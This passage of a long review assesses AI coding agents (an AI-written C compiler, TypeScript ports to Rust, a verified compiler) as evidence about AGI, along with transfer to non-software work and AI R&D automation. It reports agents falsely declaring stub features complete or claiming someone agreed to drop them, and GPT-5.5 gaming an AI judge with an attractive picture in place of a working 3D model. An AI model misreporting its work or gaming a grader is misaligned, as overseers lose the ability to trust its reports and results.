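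GPT-5's results also suggest that many failures on long tasks come from something particular in the task that the model can't do, rather than from random slips. If random slips caused the failures, GPT-5 should succeed on about half of its attempts at each task near its horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

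METR's time horizons probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. OpenAI's figures aren't exactly comparable with METR's, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate and may choose harder ones as models improve.

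METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

A model with a 12-hour horizon built a compiler that, in Regehr's view, many programmers couldn't write in six months. It seems to have succeeded mainly because the tests divided most of the project into short tasks with clear results. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and hundreds of failing compiler tests are somewhat like those problems. The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel until Carlini found a way to divide that work too.

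### What people supplied

Carlini chose the task and part of the design. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, and added new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. He says the checker has to be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project he set up continuous integration, which automatically tests every change before it can join the shared code.

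He also designed the tests around the model's weaknesses. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and wrote the details to a searchable file. Because Claude can't track time and would spend hours running tests, he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could detect anything it had broken, but the samples differed between agents.

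The comparison with GCC perhaps helped most, because GCC already did what the agents' compiler was supposed to do, although the agents still had to diagnose and repair each fault themselves. Few projects have a finished program to compare against, since people seldom need a new program that does exactly what an existing one does.

Nobody seems to have published a version of the project without the GCC comparison or with weaker tests, so we can't say how much each part contributed. Studies of smaller tasks have varied the tools and the model separately.

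### What happens when the tools change

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters on 699 C programming tasks. Each model first had one attempt at each task without tools. As an agent, it could then try up to five times and saw the GCC compiler's error messages after each failure. Access to GCC raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B went from 18.0% to 97.4%, a higher rate than any model reached without GCC, including one 17 times its size.

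Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, because the models without GCC had only one. A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing, and Kjellberg and colleagues checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models. With GCC, useless or broken programs fell from 26 of 48 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. GCC's messages helped the models fix errors that GCC can detect, such as a missing bracket, but did much less to help them solve the task.

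Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, studied a task closer to CCC, repairing real bugs in LLVM's optimiser. They built tools that reproduce a bug, show where it occurs and test a proposed fix. With a general-purpose agent, DeepSeek V3.2 passed the tests on 24.0% of 229 bugs without these tools and 38.9% with them. The gain came entirely from easy and medium bugs, while on the hardest, which required changes to several files, it passed 17.4% either way.

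They also compared the general agent with one they had designed for LLVM. An LLVM developer then judged whether each fix that passed the tests was valid.

| Model | General agent: passed | Valid | LLVM agent: passed | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 1.7% | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21.0% | 6.6% | 51.5% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.9% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 4.4% |

The specialised agent added only 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's pass rate but 30 to GPT-5's. DeepSeek did worse with the agent because the model often failed to follow the required format for using the tools. The benefit of a harness depends on the model, so there is no single correct way to work out how much of a result is due to each. The same was true of ARC-AGI-3, where a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

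The review also shows that bad fixes can pass a large set of tests. Each bug came with an average of about 700 regression tests, which check that old features still work. Yet for every model, fewer than 42% of the fixes that passed were valid, though only one reviewer judged them. People find these bugs hard too, and LLVM's developers had to correct more than half of their original fixes after review. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are probably out of date, but stronger models can still pass an incomplete test with a bad fix.

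### Are such agents hybrids?

Marcus argues that agents like these are neurosymbolic, meaning they combine a neural network with software that follows explicit rules. He thinks their success supports what he has long recommended and shows that a language model is not enough by itself. The neurosymbolic label seems right for CCC's agents, since the project would probably have failed without GCC and the test suites.

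The usual reply is that the symbolic part is small and ordinary. Carlini's loop contains only three commands, and human programmers also use GCC, git and test suites but still get credit for their own reasoning. This reply somewhat understates the software, since Claude Code is itself a substantial program. But a good model can perform well with a simple harness. With the same general agent and ordinary command-line tools, GPT-4o scored 21.6% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 65.0%, though memorised solutions may have inflated both scores.

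Tests can reject a bad compiler, but CCC's harness had no rules for designing an intermediate representation or finding the cause of a bug, so the model had to supply them. This differs from the hybrid in which people write the reasoning rules and the network handles only perception or language.

Marcus may be right that the agents are hybrids, but that wouldn't support the insufficiency view, because the software around Opus 4.6 was neither a new architecture nor a new method of learning. His objection would be stronger if models could never learn to find their own mistakes without an outside program. Self-checking worked poorly in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, which gives this some support, but only for models that didn't reason before answering. People also miss many of their own bugs when they reread their code, which is why compiler teams keep large test suites.

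## Have later projects gone beyond the first compiler?

Carlini thought CCC had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do, because late fixes kept breaking other features. If newer models got past these limits, that would be evidence against the view that agents stall on long projects for reasons that more training can't remove.

The most direct test would be to give a newer model the same task, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Developers have published several ports, some programs that agents wrote from manuals, and a compiler with a machine-checked proof. These projects show clear progress, though mostly on problems other than those that stopped CCC.

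### Porting and writing from a specification

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language so that it behaves the same way. A compiler's existing source code shows how to store types, for example, and in what order to check them. A specification such as the C standard defines what a program should do when it runs, but whoever writes the compiler still has to design it. A port is also easier to check, because anyone unsure what the new program should do can run the old one.

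A successful port is therefore weak evidence of design ability. It is better evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors, since a very large amount of code has to work together. The model is given an existing compiler to port, so it hardly matters whether it also remembers one from its training.

### Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to port it from the language Zig to Rust. *8th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes his post explaining why. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code, and Rust frees most memory automatically.

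Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could check the new version as well as the old one. This let a harness automate much of the initial port. Sumner began the port as an experiment with an early version of the model that Anthropic later released as Mythos and Fable, and didn't expect it to work. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so his account is not independent evidence about its models.

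### Two ports of the TypeScript compiler

TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. Its compiler checks for type errors, such as text passed to a function that takes a number, and then removes the types to leave ordinary JavaScript. In July 2026 Microsoft released version 7, which it had ported to the language Go. The developer Theo Browne wanted a version in Rust.

He first tried OpenAI's models. That attempt took several months and over $400,000 of tokens at list prices, according to Antipov (2026) in *$24 047 за две недели. Claude переписал компилятор TypeScript на Rust*. It produced more than 1.3 million lines of Rust that were only about 84% compatible with the original. TypeScript.fm's *Theo's $420K TS-Rust Port, bun check, and Deno Joins Cloudflare* (2026) gives the cost as more than $420,000.

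Browne then switched to Claude Opus 5.5, which started over and had a first working version in about ten hours. Finishing it took about two more weeks and $24,047, close to CCC's time and cost. The result, tsc-rs, passes all 184,773 tests ported from the Go version. On 120 open-source projects, its output differs from Microsoft's only because of known problems and cases where the Go compiler's own output varies with the order of execution. It checks types in about half the time.

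This isn't a fair comparison between the two companies' models. Claude ported the Go version, while the earlier attempt seems to have started from the older TypeScript one. Microsoft's programmers had already adapted the design to a language that compiles to machine code, which probably made Claude's port much easier. The figures also come from the project itself, and Browne admits he hasn't read the generated code line by line. The project's page, pingdotgg's *ts-rust*, still calls it experimental.

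A separate port makes the result more credible. Schwenk's *tsrs* (2026) reports that a Rust version written entirely by agents cut his company's code-checking time from 80 seconds to 7. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now helps develop it. Its *Introducing tsrs* (2026) reports that tsrs is up to eight times faster than TypeScript 7.0 and uses about 70% less memory, in benchmarks whose settings Microsoft's TypeScript team helped match.

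A plain translation from Go to Rust probably wouldn't run eight times faster, so someone must have improved the design too. Microsoft's 7.1 beta, which is up to 2.5 times faster than 7.0, includes some optimisations from tsrs. But Cloudflare's engineers have also been reworking the code, so it isn't clear how many of the improvements came from agents.

Cloudflare says that people had tried many times to port TypeScript, but only Microsoft's own team had succeeded. Two working ports within weeks of each other are strong evidence that agents can now do this kind of work, although neither is a finished replacement. The tsrs port still prints errors in a different order, and its developers plan to merge it with tsc-rs before a stable release. tsz-org, which is building another TypeScript compiler in Rust with AI assistance, warns that its errors and output may also differ from TypeScript's.

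These ports don't test CCC's weakest parts, because a compiler that produces JavaScript doesn't have to assign registers, encode instructions or link object files. But it must still reject faulty programs, which CCC often failed to do. TypeScript's tests include many faulty programs with the errors the compiler should report, so passing them suggests that agents can handle faulty programs correctly when the tests and the original code cover them.

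### Kimi's SysY compiler

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used its model Kimi K2.6 to write a compiler for SysY, reportedly in ten hours and with 140 tests. SysY is a small subset of C that Chinese universities use to teach compilers. It has numbers, arrays, functions and loops, but no structs or preprocessor.

This was new code, not a port, but the task was much easier than CCC's, since students write SysY compilers as coursework. A perfect score on only 140 tests would also not rule out miscompilation. CCC did very well on its test suites and still miscompiled many random programs.

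### Ten utilities written from their manuals

At about the same time as CCC, the developers of Cursor made an early attempt to write a large program without porting an existing one. Their agents produced around 1.3 million lines of code for a web browser in six days. The browser could display Google's home page, but it had many bugs and relied on parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a Servo maintainer who called the browser "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine.

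Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran a more careful test with a newer model. They had Opus 4.8 agents write ten standard Linux utilities in C from their manuals. The agents could use public test suites but could not read or run the original programs. When a manual was unclear, a person could run the original and tell the agents what it did. Separate agents planned each program, wrote it, compared it with the manual and looked for security faults.

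The researchers then compared the AI-written programs with the human-written ones by fuzzing, or feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. They used 4,280 test files, about 12 gigabytes in total, and also AFL++, a tool that keeps changing the inputs that reach new parts of the code. After tracing each failure to its cause and counting each bug once, they found 19 bugs in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions.

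Some of these were in libraries that the programs use. Excluding those, the count is 13 to 2. One of the two is a hang in dc, a calculator, when computing an enormous power exactly, and the original hangs in the same way. The other is in ptx, a program that makes indexes, where a slow method took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

This is good evidence that agents can write code that resists unexpected input, but it doesn't show that the new programs are better overall, because fuzzing doesn't detect wrong answers. Some new versions also avoided a crash by doing less. The original file-transfer program tnftp crashed while converting certain characters, whereas the new one silently drops every non-English character typed at its prompt. In other cases the new design was better. The original make crashed when a variable referred to itself indirectly, while the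 agents' version stops with an error.

The new make also shows that an agent's own tests can be misleading. Programmers use make to run the steps that build other software. The agents' version, about 14,000 lines of code, passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by trying to build Linux and 17 other packages, including SQLite and PostgreSQL. Fixing them took about another week. The text viewer less passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, but eleven of its command-line options did nothing.

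The model therefore still depended on people to find what it had missed. This may be why models score lower on whole-program benchmarks, where nobody helps them. Opus 4.6, for example, failed most of the tasks in Meta's E2E-SWE, though it is older than the model that wrote the utilities.

### How often agents make mistakes

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) records the whole development of a 21,000-line Python program that Claude Sonnet models wrote over several weeks. The program recovers message formats from compiled Apple software. Leith gave 678 instructions but wrote none of the code or tests.

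In 14.3% of the cases where the model generated code, its own tests later caught a real error. The true error rate must be higher, since this figure excludes errors the tests missed. About one in four or five replies also contained a factual mistake. The model's statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design change.

These rates come from one project, and language models did much of the classification. They fit what Shafique and colleagues saw. Their agents sometimes declared a feature complete when it was only a stub, or claimed that someone had agreed to leave it out. Both studies suggest that newer agents still make mistakes, but finish long projects because something catches those mistakes, much as CCC's test suites did.

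### A compiler with a proof

Testing a compiler reveals only the faults that affect the programs someone tries. A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked proof that every program it compiles will behave as its source code requires. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler that took human researchers years to build.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) presents Axon as the first verified source-to-assembly compiler that a coding agent wrote entirely. Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT and the National University of Singapore, supervised Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as they wrote the compiler and its proofs in Lean.

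The basic translation has a proof that covers every program, but the optimisations do not. Each time an optimisation changes a program, it must also produce a certificate, which is a list of facts showing why the new version does the same as the old one. For example, if a program sets x to 5 and an optimisation later replaces x + 1 with 6, the certificate would state that x is 5 at that point. A checker tests 31 conditions, and if any fails, Axon discards the change and keeps the old version. A separate proof shows that the checker never accepts a change that alters what the program does.

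The proof does not cover the parser, the printer that writes out the assembly language, or the model of the processor. No formal description of the actual hardware was available, so the agent could only prove that a compiled program would run correctly on that model.

Rinard tested the printer and the processor model by running random assembly programs in the model and on a real machine. In the first half-hour, 82% of 8,200 programs exposed a fault. For some instructions, the printer always wrote the same register, whichever one the compiler had chosen. The processor model also compared the bits of decimal numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reverses the order of negative ones, so that −2 counts as greater than −1. A valid proof based on such a model can therefore be wrong about the real machine.

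Opus 4.8 agents fixed these faults with five repairs for about $19, and tests with 4,600 more random programs found no further faults. The parser had a simpler problem. It rejected all 13.8 million programs that Axon's own source-code printer produced, apparently because nobody had tested the two together. Four small repairs fixed that for about $5. The mismatch was mainly in format, so it doesn't show that Axon couldn't read ordinary programs.

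The checker caught a serious fault in how Axon assigned registers. Axon sometimes put two values in the same register while the program still needed the first. A mistake like this could silently produce a wrong program in CCC, but Axon's checker rejected the certificate, so the only effect was a lost optimisation.

Random tests of the optimisations led to 14 more repairs, eight of which changed the checker and its proof. The largest repair took 79 minutes and about $44, and added 196 lines of proof. So the agents could keep a proof valid while changing the code it covered. But Axon compiles a small language, and its developers had tested it on only a few numerical programs. Nobody seems to have shown that agents can do the same with a compiler for the whole of C.

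As in CCC, most random inputs exposed a fault in Axon, but a few repairs removed every fault these tests could find. Rinard concludes that the agent had made isolated mistakes, rather than writing code that worked only on its original tests. Regehr's 11 fixes to CCC suggest the same.

### Which of CCC's limits have later projects passed?

The most important of CCC's limits for the argument about transformers is that repairs kept breaking other features. Opus 4.8 agents had the same trouble with `less` and `make`, which needed hundreds of saved changes. But the agents usually found and repaired what they had broken, and both programs eventually became stable. Neither program has more than 20,000 lines, about a fifth of CCC's size. The TypeScript ports suggest that agents can get further on a larger program, but the agents doing those ports had an existing design to follow.

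The speed of compiled programs has improved less. LCCC, the modified version of CCC, assigns registers better, but most of the gap with GCC remains.

| CCC's limit | Passed since? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts faulty programs | Yes, in a port | tsc-rs passes the tests ported from Microsoft's compiler |
| Silently produces wrong programs | Yes, for a small language | Axon's proofs and certificate checker, apart from the unproved parts |
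| Repairs break other features | Partly | Utilities of up to 20,000 lines became stable after many rounds |
| Code below expert quality | Partly | Shafique and colleagues found some designs better than the originals and some worse |
| Compiled programs run slowly | No | LCCC closed only a small part of the gap |
| Can't fully replace an existing compiler | No | tsc-rs and tsrs still differ from Microsoft's version |
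| No 16-bit code generator for starting Linux on a PC | Apparently not tested | The TypeScript ports and Axon don't need one |
| Unreliable assembler and linker | Apparently not tested | Axon uses existing ones, and TypeScript needs neither |

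## Does success at software carry over to other kinds of work?

CCC, the TypeScript ports and Axon are all programs, but most paid work isn't programming. Anyone who argues from an AI-written compiler to AGI has to assume that the abilities used to write the compiler carry over to work such as planning a clinical trial or designing a house. One reason to doubt this is that current training methods suit software unusually well.

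### Why software suits present training

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at writing sorting functions. A program can test each function on a thousand lists in well under a second. The model can write a hundred versions, and RL makes it more likely to write functions like the ones that pass. A failed attempt wastes only a little computing time. Programmers have also published a lot of code, often with its tests, bug reports and a record of every change, so pretraining gives the model a good start.

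By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a tree-care company that wants a 60-second animated advertisement, set to a voiceover, that will make people trust the brand. A program can check the length, but not whether viewers would trust the company. No test exists until the client decides what they want, and clients often find that out only by looking at drafts. People could score the attempts instead, but scoring a million of them at five minutes each would take one person about 40 working years.

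A computer can check some work outside software, such as a mathematical proof written in Lean, as easily as it can run a program. And some qualities of software are hard to test, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. So the premise that matters is that ability on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

### Research questions without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

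An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, GPU time for experiments and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent couldn't look up the original authors' findings. Those authors, who knew the question well, then graded its paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

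The research was much worse. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

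Each agent could get feedback by sending drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When a compiler test fails, the agent can see what the output should have been, but when a reviewer calls the data unconvincing, the agent still has to work out what better data would look like.

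Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and most of the failures recurred. In an earlier experiment, a similar agent using the older Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself. Together, the results suggest that the agents in the detector experiment lacked research judgement rather than the ability to work for days.

Two questions are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The original researchers had also spent months on their own work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Stronger models have come out since.

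OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show a similar division of labour. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the cases. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI still believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. That view seems consistent with the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, because an intern doesn't choose the question or decide when the evidence is good enough.

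### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours, about 25 hours each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

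When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Part of the rise came from a better harness, in which a second agent criticised each draft and the first agent revised it. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Fable 5 fell short on five projects out of six, but the best score rose sixfold in less than a year, and the rise matters more for a forecast. If the score had stayed near 2.5% while programming improved, that would have been strong evidence against transfer.

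The results count against applying METR's time horizons to other work. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often the longer a task takes a person. On the freelance projects, the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of work that a skilled person can do quickly but the agents still can't do. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software may therefore fail at a one-hour task in another field.

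Even a high score would leave some of a freelancer's work untested. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. The client has already written the brief and collected the files, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants.

### Can developers make other work checkable?

Developers can extend RL beyond software by building practice environments in which a computer scores the result. These environments can take a lot of work to prepare. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents can use a desktop computer as an office worker would, includes 31 websites built for the test. Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the earlier version, and most require information from at least two applications or services.

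*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a test of 108 tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Software scores the outcome, and a language model plays the user when an agent needs information or permission. Another test, Agents' Last Exam, has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. It compares the agent's files with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Such environments could make it possible to train agents on a great deal of office work with RL, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as a good result.

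An AI judge might do this for work that has no reference answer. The Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects and calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier models. But it passed far too many projects by newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is encouraging because RL mainly depends on identifying the better attempts. But training against a flawed judge also rewards attempts that exploit its errors. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed. The judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to detect this, and operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst.

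The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment rejected both bad papers, but there was no good paper for comparison, so they may simply have rejected everything.

### Evidence for transfer

Experiments on smaller models show that RL on one subject can improve performance in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained with RL also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. However, among more than 20 existing reasoning models, most that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere.

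*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers six subjects. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the RL problems came from other subjects. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly needed practice in the subject itself. The paper suggests that this is because pretraining covers these three subjects less. If so, RL on code may help most where the model already has plenty of knowledge. A computer could check the answers in all six subjects, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to work that is harder to check, such as the tree-care advertisement.

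Supporters also cite the general factor, the finding that a model which does well on one test tends to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found this pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, and psychologists have long found it in people. But larger models usually have more training of every kind, so their scores would rise together even if learning to program taught them nothing else.

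*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that progress is broad. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. Abilities mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Recent progress is therefore unlikely to be confined to code. The study doesn't show that progress in coding caused the rest, because developers also train their models on other kinds of work.

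Progress still seems uneven. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported a rapid succession of new mathematical proofs by AI systems, but called the systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The judgment about writing is one commentator's opinion, but the contrast is what we would expect if models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

### Could models find what is missing?

Software ability might be enough to lead to AGI even if it transfers poorly to other work. If agents became good enough at AI research to find whatever present systems lack, they wouldn't need to be good at law or design themselves, because a system built from their discovery could learn those things.

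Much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, so it can be checked. The hard part is choosing what to measure. An agent can try thousands of ways to raise a score for continual learning, but this helps only if a high score means a system really learns on the job. Deciding whether it does takes the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges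 the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even if AI leads about a quarter of the work, research may not speed up much. If that quarter took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5.

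The estimates have risen since. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

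Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this judgment on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also warns that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. A doubled pace on such an index is weak evidence that models are getting closer to the abilities critics say are missing.

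People are still involved in developing AI. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company's researchers mainly use the models as assistants, and that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

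But full automation may not be necessary. If people keep choosing the questions and agents do the rest twice as fast, a discovery ten years away might take five. This assumes that faster engineering brings new ideas sooner. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving scores on known measures. If it depends mostly on the latter, agents without much research judgement could still advance it considerably.

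If transformer agents did find an architecture that learns on the job, and it became an AGI, the critics would have been right that AGI needed something transformers lacked. But improving transformers would still have been a way to get there, as supporters claim, even though the AGI itself would not be a transformer.

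## Would a different architecture do better?

Researchers have already designed many alternatives to the transformer. If one did much better with the same data and computing power, that would support the claim that the architecture is the obstacle to AGI. Models with most of their attention layers replaced have done somewhat better in controlled tests, but only by about as much as a transformer would gain from twice the compute. Nobody seems to have published a test of the more radical designs at anything near the scale of a leading model.

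### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Released models that differ in architecture usually also differ in data, training recipe and scale, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. But the company credits better data and training as well as the new architecture, so the figure doesn't show how much the architecture contributed.

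To compare two designs fairly, researchers should train both on the same text with the same compute. Matching the number of weights isn't enough, because some designs use each weight several times per token. Researchers should also tune both designs with equal effort, which is hard to check. They usually tune their own design more carefully than the baseline, but the standard settings favour transformers, because developers have been refining them since 2017.

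A fair comparison between architectures also has to use the same later training and the same harness. Switching the harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, more than most architectures differ by.

### Linear attention and state-space models

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention uses the simplified formula from the discussion of in-context learning, which combines all the keys and values in one matrix, S, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba also update a fixed-size state at each token, and the token determines how much of the old state to keep.

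Linear attention saves a lot of memory. K3 uses it in 69 of its 93 layers. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from developers of software for running models, estimates that a million-token text takes about 27 gigabytes on each GPU, compared with about 105 if every layer used ordinary attention.

The disadvantage is that facts stored in the same matrix interfere with one another. Suppose a text says that Maria lives in Lisbon and later that she has moved to Oslo. A plain sum contains both cities, so looking up Maria's home returns a blend. The delta rule avoids this by first reading what S already returns for the key k, then writing only the difference from the new value v:

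S_new = S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

If k has length one and β is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one. A smaller β keeps some of the old value. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, also lets different parts of S fade at different rates. But with keys of 128 numbers, S can hold at most 128 associations without interference, so linear attention is still poor at recalling one exact detail from a long text.

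Developers therefore combine the two kinds of layer in hybrids. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Using more ordinary attention layers improved recall considerably but barely changed general language modelling. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each ordinary one. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model has 15 ordinary layers out of 60, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and K3 has 24 out of 93.

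Some linear layers can also follow a list of rearrangements of any length, which a single pass of a transformer probably can't do. The layer in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies S by I − 2βkkᵀ at each token, apart from some fading. If β is close to 1 and k is (1, −1) ÷ √2, this swaps the first two columns of S, and any rearrangement is a series of swaps. Without the factor of 2, the layer can weaken or erase what S holds but can't swap its columns. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 leave that factor out, so these hybrids save memory without gaining this ability.

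### Have hybrids beaten transformers on equal terms?

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid with 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and a version with ordinary attention throughout. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 47.2 for ordinary attention. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot, which ran this comparison, developed the hybrid design itself, but *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids had a lower loss than ordinary transformers at equal training compute.

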